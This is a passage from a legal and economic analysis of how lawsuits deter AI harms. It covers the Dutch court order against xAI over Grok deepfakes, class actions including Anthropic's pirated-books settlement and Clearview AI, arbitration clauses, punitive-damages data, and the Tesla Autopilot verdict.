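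It is unclear whether xAI has complied with the Dutch order. There seem to be no public reports that it sent the written confirmation, appealed or paid a penalty. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described an investigation that found such images still available through Grok. That does not establish a breach, because the order concerns Dutch residents and, for adults, covers making and distributing images, not whether old ones remain online. If xAI disputed a breach, Offlimits would have to prove it. Under Dutch law, each day's penalty also lapses after six months unless Offlimits acts to preserve it.

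The lawsuit also did not cause the restrictions that xAI introduced in January, which came before Offlimits' first letter, amid a public outcry. It did lead to an enforceable order and a meeting with the companies' lawyers, which they offered only after Offlimits had sued. Victims did not have to find a lawyer, or even know that a picture of them existed, so the low claim rate that weakens damages suits did not matter, but the victims received nothing.

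The €10 million cap is far more than a cheap filter would cost, but it weakens the threat because a company of xAI's size could pay it if it thought the feature was worth more. Offlimits could then go back to court and ask for a higher penalty.

### One MP's claim in London

Jess Asato, a British MP, is suing as an individual for a court order requiring permanent safeguards in Grok. She is also seeking damages, and is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. After she publicly criticised Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, users made images of her, including a video that she says shows her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault.

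Asato announced the suit at the beginning of June (ABC News, *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, 2026). Musk's company filed its defence in November, denying liability (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026). After more than five months, the two sides had only set out their positions. The comparison with Amsterdam is not entirely fair, because Asato wants a final ruling and compensation, while the Dutch order is provisional.

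Her case could resolve more than the Dutch one did. Her lawyers, who include a senior barrister, argue that developers must answer for how they design their tools, according to *Who answers for AI?*, a note on the claim by the law firm Slaughter and May. A judgment in her favour would give other victims a basis for claiming damages. But if she loses, she could owe a large part of the company's costs unless she has insurance.

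An English charity could not easily spare her that risk by doing what Offlimits did. UK data protection law lets a non-profit body sue on behalf of people who have authorised it, but in 2021 the government decided against letting such bodies sue without authorisation, so at least one victim would have to discover the images and come forward.

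## Class actions: who is paid and whether companies change

The result of an American class action for damages binds everyone it covers, including people who never heard of the case, unless they opt out. This could matter more to an AI developer than any fee rule. In the earlier example of 10,000 deepfake victims with $60,000 of harm each, the developer's bill came to $33.6 million because only 1% of them sued. If one plaintiff could sue on behalf of all of them, with the same 60% chance of winning, the developer would expect to pay $360 million in damages.

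Before that can happen, a judge has to certify the class, which means deciding that the case can go ahead on everyone's behalf.

### What a judge checks

Federal judges apply Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to class actions. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, summarises the rule's requirements. The first four in the table apply to every class, and the last two apply to classes that seek money.

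| Requirement | Deepfake class | Chatbot-injury class |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people to name each as a plaintiff | Easy to meet, since one tool can harm thousands | Probably met, since about forty people are often enough |
| At least one shared question | Should the developer have installed a filter? | Did the company know that its safeguards failed in long conversations? |
| Lead plaintiff's claim is typical | Yes, if the same version of the tool made the images | Doubtful, because people's histories differ |
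| Lead plaintiff will protect the others | Possible conflict between women whose images spread and those whose images did not | Possible conflict between bereaved families and people who recovered |
| Shared questions outweigh individual ones | Depends on the law she sues under | Probably not |
| Better than separate suits | Yes, because few victims would sue alone | Doubtful, because a claim over a death can pay for its own lawyer |

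The fifth requirement causes most of the difficulty. Whether an image tool needed a filter has the same answer for every victim, but the harm from a fake picture varies from person to person. If a statute fixes the damages, the judge does not have to measure each victim's harm. In a chatbot case, the judge would have to ask what the chatbot told each person and whether that person would have come to harm anyway.

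Class actions for mass injuries have been rare since 1997, when the US Supreme Court rejected a nationwide asbestos settlement. Fitzpatrick (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards*, tried to collect every class settlement that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007, and found almost none for mass injuries. People harmed by chatbots will probably have to sue individually, although a single judge may manage the early stages of many cases.

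Subscribers would have an easier case if they claimed that a company had advertised its chatbot as safer than it was. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to iPhone buyers who said it had exaggerated Siri's AI abilities, according to Maatman and Riley (2026) in *Duane Morris Class Action Review*. Such a settlement compensates buyers for a product that fell short of its advertising, but it would do little for a family whose son had died.

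### How AI changes the test

Legal scholars who study AI class actions describe two opposing effects. One is that a class is easier to certify when a single algorithm replaces many human decisions. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a class of about 1.5 million women who accused Walmart of discrimination, partly because thousands of managers had made the pay and promotion decisions separately. If one AI system had made them, lawyers could have tested it for bias once for the whole class. Renters have used similar reasoning against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. A second group of renters has a $218 million settlement.

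Personalised AI makes it harder to combine claims in a class action. Investors who read the same misleading brochure have nearly the same claim, but each chatbot user has a different conversation. Chatbots also give different answers to the same question, so even customers who ask the same thing may have different cases.

Lawmakers can influence which effect is stronger. They could make the developer liable for how it built the model, which is the same for every victim, as well as for what each user did with it. They could also make the prohibited act enough for liability, so that a woman whose image someone faked would not have to prove that she lost a job or became ill.

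A harder proposal deals with harm that shows up only in statistics. Suppose a broker's chatbot steered 5,000 customers into products that earned the broker more, and an honest chatbot would have recommended those products to only 4,000 of them. Nobody can tell which 1,000 customers lost out. A court could calculate the damages for 1,000 people and divide the total equally among all 5,000. Each victim would get only a fifth of full compensation, and 4,000 people who were not harmed would get money, but the company would pay for the harm it did. The same method might work for chatbot injuries if researchers could show that a design change had made some harm more common. But judges have mostly refused to use it in toxic chemical cases, and the Supreme Court has been wary of statistical shortcuts in class actions.

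### The injury requirement

Even after a class is certified, a federal court can deny damages to some of its members. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Federal law gave them a fixed sum without proof of loss. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not enough, because the Constitution lets federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete harm. The 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to outsiders could sue, according to the Federalist Society's summary. The other 6,332 could not recover damages, because the false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

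The majority required a harm similar to one for which American courts have traditionally allowed suits. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) explains that publishing a false alert qualified because it resembled defamation, and the match did not have to be exact. A sexual deepfake that someone posts online should pass this test. Molly Kelley's case is less certain because her friend kept the pictures to himself. She could argue that he invaded her privacy, or that her distress at finding out was itself a harm, a question the Court left open. A woman who never found out could not claim distress and, in practice, would not have a lawyer.

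If the share of the 10,000 deepfake victims who could show that others had seen the pictures matched the share of TransUnion's class that had standing, fewer than 2,300 could recover in federal court. Solove and Citron argue in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that the ruling has badly weakened privacy laws that rely on private suits. State courts don't have to follow it, so a plaintiff with a state-law claim may be better off there.

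### Where the money goes

Fitzpatrick found 688 federal class action settlements, worth about $33 billion. Judges awarded nearly $5 billion, or 15%, to the lawyers for fees and expenses. The average fee was higher, at about 25% of the settlement, because lawyers took a smaller percentage of the biggest settlements. Three-quarters of the money came from suits by investors, so all other settlements, over issues from wages to defective products, were worth about $4 billion a year.

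These are the amounts that companies agreed to pay, and sometimes they pay much less. In many consumer cases, the company doesn't know who bought the product, so people must fill in a claim form to get any money. The FTC's staff obtained data on 149 settlements, mostly from 2013 to 2015, from the firms that administer them. In the median case that required a claim, 9% of the people notified filed one. Weighted by the number of recipients, the average was 4%. Offering more money was not associated with more claims, which suggests that people ignored the notices or distrusted them. In a separate online survey, about half of those who read a sample email about a settlement understood what it was.

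How much a low response weakens deterrence depends on how the settlement pays victims. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $1,000 to each of 10,000 victims, and 4% file claims. If it pays only those who file, it spends $400,000. If it puts $10 million into a fund that the claimants share, and none of the money is returned, it still spends the full $10 million, though victims who missed the notice get nothing.

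Lawyers may accept a settlement that costs the company less if their fee does not depend on how many people file claims. After a data breach at California Pizza Kitchen, only 1.8% of the people covered by a settlement filed claims. The settlement was worth an estimated $950,000, and the lawyers requested $800,000 in fees, according to a summary of the Ninth Circuit's *In re California Pizza Kitchen Data Breach Litigation* (2025). WilmerHale's *Settlement Scrutiny in the Wake of 2018 Amendments to Rule 23(e)* (2026) reports that appeals courts have become more willing to reverse settlements over high fees and low claims rates.

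Recent totals are much larger. Plaintiffs filed more than 13,000 class actions in federal courts in 2025, according to CFO Dive (2026). Maatman and Riley, who defend companies, put settlements at $79 billion in 2025 and $53.8 billion in the first half of 2026. One agreement, between merchants and the card networks Visa and Mastercard, makes up $34 billion of the 2026 total. Both totals include government lawsuits and count only the largest settlements, so they are not comparable with Fitzpatrick's.

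### Do class actions deter?

Very few researchers have directly tested whether class actions change how companies behave. Most of these researchers studied misleading accounts at listed companies, where corrected accounts leave a record of what went wrong. Jared Jennings, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2011) found that companies reported their earnings less aggressively after regulators or class-action plaintiffs had taken action against others in the same industry, and that class actions had an effect beyond that of the regulators. Justin Hopkins (2018) found that misreporting increased among companies in the western states after a 1999 ruling made such suits harder to bring there.

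The second study is stronger because a court changed the risk of a suit for some companies and not others. Both studies support the view that lawsuits deter companies, but they cover only investors' suits, which involve large sums and a rule that finance directors know well. There seems to be no comparable study of product safety or AI.

Settlement terms are weaker evidence of whether companies change. In Fitzpatrick's study, 23% of settlements included an order or a declaration of rights, such as a promise to change a business practice. The share was 37% in consumer cases and 2% in investors' cases. Investors' cases have the best evidence of deterrence, yet their settlements almost never required companies to change, which suggests that the deterrence came from the money or the publicity.

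Fitzpatrick argues in *Do Class Action Lawyers Make Too Little?* (2010) that when each person's loss is small, the main purpose of a class action is deterrence. A company that expects to pay $10 million will take the same care whether the money goes to its customers or to their lawyers. He concludes that in such cases the lawyers could in principle take all of it, because higher fees would lead to more lawsuits. On this view, the FTC's claims rates are weak evidence of whether class actions work.

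The argument assumes that the lawyers will push for the largest total. Suppose they can choose between a $10 million settlement that pays them 15%, or $1.5 million, and a $3 million settlement that pays them $2 million. The second pays them $500,000 more and saves the company $7 million. Only the judge can stop that bargain, and neither side has a reason to point out the problem.

A different objection is that lawyers choose cases that are easy to win instead of cases about serious harm. Goldberg and Hansen (2025) make this objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, that opposes new private rights to sue over AI. They point to a federal law that allows up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text, and say that lawyers have used it against companies that texted their own customers with permission. They also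 describe a woman who filed more than 600 suits over hotel websites' compliance with disability law, although she did not plan to stay at the hotels. They would leave enforcement of AI rules to state attorneys general and reserve private suits for people who have been injured.

This is a good argument against attaching fixed damages to every paperwork duty in an AI law, because a developer facing $1,000 for each missing label would spend its money on labels, perhaps at the expense of safeguards that matter more. It applies poorly to suits over sexual deepfakes, where the plaintiffs are clearly victims. Goldberg and Hansen accept that injured people should be able to sue and think existing law already lets them, but Kelley's experience suggests otherwise.

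### What fixed damages did in Illinois

Few lawyers will take a case over a right that has no clear remedy. New York's law on AI companions lets the state attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties but does not expressly let users sue. In *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* (2025), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to try suing under older consumer statutes instead, and to struggle to show what they are owed.

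By contrast, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face scan. A winning plaintiff can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that a mother suing the amusement park operator Six Flags for taking her son's thumbprint did not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Well over a thousand suits followed, many from workers who clocked in with a fingerprint. Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, and the office filed its first case in 2022.

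The comparison is good evidence on whether people sue, and the suit over Facebook's face-tagging feature offers some evidence on whether companies change. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million, and about 1.6 million people, more than a fifth of those eligible, claimed at least $345 each. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the deal, Facebook shut down the feature and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. The suit surely contributed, but regulators and the press were also putting pressure on Facebook. Many employers could comply with the law by having workers sign a form, so it may have changed their paperwork more than their use of fingerprints.

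Defendants resisted, as Florida's doctors had. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. The burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion under that rule. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one payment.

### Clearview's victims become part-owners

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service, which it sold mainly to police. If a million people in Illinois had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion. Its investors valued the company at about $225 million, so it could not have paid that much, and its lawyers could credibly say that a trial would bankrupt it.

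The two sides agreed instead that the class would receive a 23% stake in the company. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) gives the settlement's value as $51.75 million, which is 23% of $225 million. Class members would get cash only if the company was sold or listed on a stock market, or if a court-appointed official chose to take 17% of its revenue for a period instead. A judge approved the deal in March 2025, with about 39% going to the lawyers.

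Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected, partly because the settlement did not restrict what Clearview could do. The settlement also gave the victims a stake in the company that would be worth more as Clearview grew by searching more faces for paying customers. A cash payment of $51.75 million would have hurt the company more, if it could have raised the money.

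An earlier suit under the same Illinois law did more to change Clearview's conduct, although the victims received no money. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union and several community groups, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database, and to stop serving any customer in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Like the Dutch foundation that sued xAI, these plaintiffs sought a court order, so the company's inability to pay mattered much less.

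### Anthropic and the pirated books

The largest AI settlement so far involves copyright. Three writers, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was lawful. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and he sent the claims over those copies to trial. A month later he certified a class.

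The class was possible because the claim concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, so the main question for each download was whether the title was on a list. A claim that Claude's answers copied the books would have needed a separate comparison for each one.

Copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The parties counted 482,460 works after removing duplicates and books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time.

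| Amount per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic settled in late summer 2025, a few months before the trial date. Even the minimum damages would have been large, and a company that expected to win most of its arguments could not safely ignore the bottom row of the table. Without fixed damages, each writer would have had to prove a loss, which might have been the price of one copy.

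In December 2025 the lawyers asked for $300 million, a fifth of the $1.5 billion fund. At that rate about $2,500 per work would remain, which a trade author would by default split equally with the publisher. Writers who had not registered their copyrights in time got nothing. The deal accounts for nearly all of the $1.59 billion total in Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend # 1* for the ten largest generative-AI and cryptocurrency settlements of 2025.

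Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to retrain or withdraw any model. It had changed how it got books before the suit. In early 2024, it hired a former Google Books executive and began buying printed books in bulk and scanning them. Alsup's ruling describes employees who had become wary of pirated copies for legal reasons. That is unusually direct evidence of deterrence, although the threat came from copyright law in general rather than this case.

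The settlement probably discourages other developers from pirating books, since a pirated book could cost them $3,100 and a second-hand one might cost $20 to buy and scan. Still, the $1.5 billion total was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that September. The settlement does much less to encourage developers to pay authors for training, because Alsup held that buying a copy was enough. Some developers had been signing licences with news publishers since 2023, so later licences are not clear evidence of the settlement's effect.

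Deepfake victims have no equivalent claim against developers under federal law, since the intimate-images statute reaches only people who disclose a picture.

### Signing away the class action

Many companies avoid class actions through their terms of service. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver requires each customer to bring a claim alone. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers contained both, with 30 days to opt out.

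The Supreme Court has strongly supported arbitration clauses that bar class actions. In 2011 it enforced one against a California couple who complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a "free" phone. Two years later it enforced another against merchants who would each have had to spend several hundred thousand dollars on an expert to recover at most about $39,000. A deepfake victim who must spend $100,000 to win $60,000 would face the same obstacle if such a clause bound her.

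In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, examined about 420 class settlements over consumer finance from a five-year period. They were worth $2.7 billion, of which 18% went to lawyers' fees and expenses. At least 34 million people received at least $1.1 billion in cash, or about $32 each. By contrast, in the roughly 1,060 arbitrations filed in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators awarded consumers a total of less than $175,000 in damages. Credit-card companies with arbitration clauses used them to block class actions in 65% of the cases brought against them. More than three-quarters of cardholders surveyed did not know whether their contract had an arbitration clause.

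*The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Arbitration Study*, a critique on the University of Virginia law school's website, objects that the regulator had no data on settlements, which is how most arbitrations end. The missing settlements could narrow the gap, but they are very unlikely to close it because there are only about 600 arbitrations a year. In 2017 the regulator banned the use of arbitration clauses to block class actions, but Congress cancelled the ban before it took effect.

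Lawyers have turned arbitration clauses against companies by filing thousands of claims at once. Arbitration services charge the company a fee for each case, so it can owe millions before anyone hears a claim. In 2020 Judge Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 customers filed claims, most of them over recordings by its Alexa voice assistant. Mass arbitration can restore much of the pressure of a class action, but lawyers must sign up every claimant, and the facts stay private. Arbitration services have since cut their fees for mass filings, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advises companies to adopt terms that keep these costs down.

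A clause binds only people who agreed to it. On 13 August 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to move a privacy class action against xAI from California to Texas, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). The clause chose Texas courts and did not require arbitration, but judges ask whether the user had fair notice of either kind of clause. Freeman found that Grok's sign-up page put the notice below a line meant for existing users, in light grey and white text that was easy to miss. On the chat page, the notice was far below the box where people type. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the company could easily fix this, for example by moving the notice above the sign-up buttons. The ruling may therefore help existing users more than future ones.

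Many deepfake victims never signed up for the service, because someone else uploaded their photograph. xAI has still invoked the terms of the social network X against three plaintiffs who have accounts there. According to KQED (2026), xAI says each of them twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms, but their lawyers dispute that they agreed. xAI also sued the influencer Ashley St. Clair in Texas, claiming that she breached its terms by suing in New York over Grok's images of her, and she called its suit "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026)). A New York judge has since refused to pause the transfer of her case to Texas.

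## Punitive damages: how often they are awarded and whether companies respond

When victims have to sue one at a time, because of a class waiver or because a judge refused to certify a class, punitive damages are the main way to make a company pay for more harm than the few plaintiffs suffered. In the earlier deepfake example, where 0.6% of victims collected, the developer would have paid for all the harm only if each winner received 167 times her loss, which is far more than American courts award.

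### How often plaintiffs receive them

The best figures come from the Civil Justice Survey of State Courts, which drew on court clerks' files rather than lawyers' reports of their own wins. *Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) combined three rounds of the survey, which covered large counties between 1991 and 2001. Plaintiffs won 11,610 trials and received punitive damages in 551 of them, or just under 5%. In the median case the punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation, and about 60% of the punitive awards were below $100,000.

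*Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen and Harbacek, 2011) analysed the 2005 round for the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. That round added smaller counties. The overall rate of punitive awards was the same, but it varied greatly by type of case.

| Trials that plaintiffs won in 2005 | Number | Share with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional harm, such as assault | 426 | 30% |
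| Fraud | 661 | 23% |
| Employment | 447 | 22% |
| Medical malpractice | 567 | 1% |
| Product liability | 95 | 1% |
| All cases | 14,359 | 5% |

If a deepfake victim sues the man who made the picture, her case falls in the first row. A suit against the AI developer over a missing filter would fall in the product liability row, where the 1% is about one trial.

Plaintiffs also ask for punitive damages less often than lawyers assume. Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues (2010), in *The Decision to Award Punitive Damages*, report that other law professors expected plaintiffs to request them in nearly every case. In the 2005 files, plaintiffs had done so in only about 10% of the trials they won, and in product liability the figure was 4%. Plaintiffs who asked and won received punitive damages about 30% of the time, and about 60% of the time if their compensation was $1 million or more. So a family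 that sues over a death and has messages in which managers rejected a safeguard probably has a much better than 1% chance of receiving punitive damages.

These figures cover only the 3% or so of cases that ended in a trial. Nobody recorded how much the threat of punitive damages added to settlements. There seems to be no later national survey, so the best data on ordinary cases are more than twenty years old.

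### The largest awards, and what defendants pay

In *Bringing Predictability to the Chaos of Punitive Damages*, McMichael and Viscusi (2022) counted 167 punitive awards above $100 million since 1980 and judged their size about as predictable as deaths from catastrophic floods. Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi (2004) had earlier counted 63, attributed 95% of them to juries, and found no significant link between the size of the punitive award and the compensation. Eisenberg and Martin Wells disputed that finding. In ordinary cases the link is strong, so a developer that can forecast the compensation can roughly forecast the size of a punitive award, but it has more trouble forecasting whether there will be one.

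The average size of the largest punitive awards is misleading because one verdict makes up about half of the total. In *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, Del Rossi and Viscusi (2009) counted 100 of these awards by the end of 2008, averaging $3.0 billion each. An appeals court threw out the largest, a Florida verdict of roughly $145 billion against tobacco companies.

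Defendants often pay less than the jury awarded. *Do Defendants Pay What Juries Award* (Hyman, Black and colleagues, 2007) traced 306 malpractice verdicts in Texas. With interest, the verdicts came to $482 million, and the plaintiffs received $212 million. In cases worth more than $2.5 million, the median plaintiff lost 61% of the verdict. The biggest reason was the limit on the defendant's insurance policy, while reductions by judges explained only about 3% of the gap. A rich AI developer could pay more than its policy covers, but a small company behind a nudification app might have little money besides its insurance, if its insurer covers AI at all.

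Cohen and Harbacek found that one side or the other appealed in 29% of trials with punitive damages, compared with 17% of all trials that plaintiffs won. *The Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Viscusi, 2004) found that courts seldom reversed the largest awards outright and that many cases settled without an appeal. But Hyman and colleagues report that awards shrank by 76% on average in the ten cases where the later adjustment was known. The reduction was proportionally smaller for Johnson & Johnson. A Missouri jury awarded more than $4 billion in punitive damages over its talcum powder, an appeals court cut that to about $1.6 billion, and the company paid.

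### The Supreme Court's limits

The US Supreme Court has set the main limits on punitive damages under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take property without due process of law. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor had bought a new BMW without being told that the company had repainted it. The jury awarded him $4,000 for the lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court found the reduced award grossly excessive. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what civil penalties the government could impose for similar conduct.

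*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the second test more precise. An insurer had refused to settle a claim against its customer, and a jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages on top of compensation that was later reduced to $1 million. The Court set no fixed maximum, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. It added that the limit may be one to one when compensation is substantial, and that a higher ratio may be acceptable if a terrible act caused little economic loss or the injury was hard to detect. Utah's courts then reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

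In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case, though it may treat that harm as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think of all the other Oregon smokers who had died. Oregon's courts later upheld the punitive award, about 97 times her compensation, on other grounds.

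The evidence conflicts on how much these rulings changed. *Shifting the Fat-Tailed Distribution of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Viscusi and McMichael, 2013) found that *State Farm* reduced the largest awards, especially the upper half of them. In a chapter summarised by the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2012), Eisenberg concluded that attempts to rein in punitive damages had failed. Both may be right, because the median ratio was 0.62 and most awards were already too far below the limit for it to affect them.

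Many states set their own limits on punitive damages. McMichael and Viscusi (2017), in *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, found that state caps reduce the size of punitive awards but not their frequency. Florida generally allows three times compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater, so a deepfake victim with $60,000 of harm could still receive punitive damages of more than eight times her loss. Texas, where xAI's terms send disputes, is stricter. Its cap depends heavily on economic loss, which humiliation seldom causes, so it would ordinarily limit the same victim's punitive damages to $200,000. In 2026 the Texas Supreme Court also ruled that the calculation uses only the defendant's own share of the economic damages, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. Several states put part of each award into a public fund (Center for Justice & Democracy, 2011), much as Polinsky and Che proposed.

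### Why the limits clash with the economic case

McMichael and Viscusi give an example that fits within the limits on punitive damages. A company's ointment causes $10 million of allergic reactions a year, and cleaning up the production process would cost $5 million. The company has a 40% chance of being held liable. Without punitive damages, it expects to pay $4 million and leaves the pollutants in the ointment. Adding $15 million in punitive damages, 1.5 times the compensatory damages, raises the expected bill to $10 million, so the company cleans up the process.

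If p is the chance of paying, the ratio has to be (1 − p)/p, which exceeds nine once p falls below 10%. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which 10,000 deepfake victims suffer $600 million of harm and 60 of them collect, on the generous assumption that all 60 receive the maximum.

| Punitive damages allowed | Damages the developer pays | Share of the harm | Chance of paying at which this ratio is enough |
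|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | 0.6% | 100% |
| Equal to compensation | $7.2 million | 1.2% | 50% |
| Three times | $14.4 million | 2.4% | 25% |
| Nine times | $36 million | 6% | 10% |
| 166 times | About $600 million | 100% | 0.6% |

If only 30% of the winners received punitive damages, as in the 2005 data, the figure in the nine-times row would fall to about $13 million, less than half of what the developer spends defending the suits.

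The conflict is plainer in *Williams*, where the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to victims who never sue. Economists want to multiply damages because of those same victims. Yet in *Gore* and later cases the Court accepted that harm that is hard to detect can justify a higher ratio. McMichael and Viscusi doubt that the justices misunderstood the arithmetic. They think the Court decided that companies are entitled to know roughly what a penalty will be, even if that weakens deterrence.

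Caution is also warranted because a jury would have to estimate how likely the company had been to escape liability, after a trial in which it was found liable. Lawyers can better account for victims who did not sue through class actions, which bring those victims into the case, and through statutes that fix damages for each violation.

### Do punitive damages make companies safer?

In a 1998 *Georgetown Law Journal* article, Viscusi examined whether the threat of punitive damages makes companies more careful. A few states, including Nebraska and Washington, generally don't allow punitive damages, so if the threat worked, those states should have had more accidents than the others. He compared accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and insurance data, and found no significant difference in safety. He concluded that punitive damages did more harm than good in safety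 and environmental cases against companies.

Eisenberg replied in the same journal that the test could not have detected an effect. In the surveys, punitive damages were awarded in under 5% of plaintiffs' wins and averaged 2.7 times compensation when they were. If those cases otherwise resemble the rest, punitive damages add roughly 12% to what losing defendants owe. Even if that increase led companies to prevent one accident in a hundred, the effect would be too small to detect by comparing a handful of states with all the others, because differences in roads, weather and industries make accident rates vary by far more than 1% between states.

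Viscusi's comparison of states has a worse problem for products sold nationally. Carmakers sell the same cars in Nebraska, which doesn't allow punitive damages, as in Alabama, which does. If fear of an Alabama jury made every car safer, drivers in Nebraska would benefit too, and the comparison would show no difference. The same problem applies to an AI model that serves the whole country from one set of servers. Comparing states might work for hospitals or nursing homes, but Hyman and colleagues found that Texas doctors rarely paid anything out of their own pockets, and when they did, it usually had nothing to do with punitive damages.

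Eisenberg's argument about the test is stronger than Viscusi's, so Viscusi's result is very weak evidence that punitive damages fail to deter. But nobody seems to have run a test that could show that they do deter.

Viscusi found in an experiment that mock jurors did not go easier on a company that had weighed the cost of a safety feature against the lives it would save, and that they tended to punish the company more if it had put a higher value on a life. An AI developer's lawyers might therefore advise engineers not to write down what a filter would cost and whom it would protect. That would be a bad result, because a company that never makes the comparison is unlikely to install the filter.

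### The crash in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest case so far to a large punitive award over an AI system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer within a lane and keep a distance from other cars, but the driver had to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

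McGee admitted fault and settled. Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that the car should have had software that kept Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers. Tesla had said it could not find the car's record of the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it.

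On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury put the total harm at $129 million, with $59 million for the parents' loss and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, to be divided between the two sets of plaintiffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

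Punitive damages in a Florida product case require proof of something close to criminal recklessness. In the Tesla case, Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider them because evidence about the company's marketing, combined with its design choices and warnings, could show that it had consciously disregarded a known danger. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, notes that the ruling also let the plaintiffs use Tesla's promotional statements in their closing argument. A chatbot company that advertises its product as safe for teenagers while its own tests show otherwise would face the same risk.

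### Which compensation counts

The punitive award is 4.7 times the compensation Tesla owes but 1.55 times the total compensation, so whether it exceeds Florida's three-to-one limit depends on which compensation counts. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times compensation, but they disagree about which compensation they meant. Tesla says the limit is based on its own share, which would cap the punitive damages at $127.7 million and its total bill at about $170 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers say it is based on all the compensation, which would allow $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

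In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She used the $129 million as the base and did not reduce the award. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The most detailed outside argument for Tesla is a brief by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and three other business groups. They cite a 2023 tobacco case in which the jury found the defendant 50% responsible and Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the defendant's share of the compensation. They add that, on Bloom's approach, a company 1% responsible for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation and could owe $3 million in punitive damages. This argument is strong legally but weaker economically. If one of the missing safeguards would have prevented the crash, Tesla's decision to omit it put the whole $129 million at risk,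 and the safeguard is no less valuable because a careless driver shared the blame.

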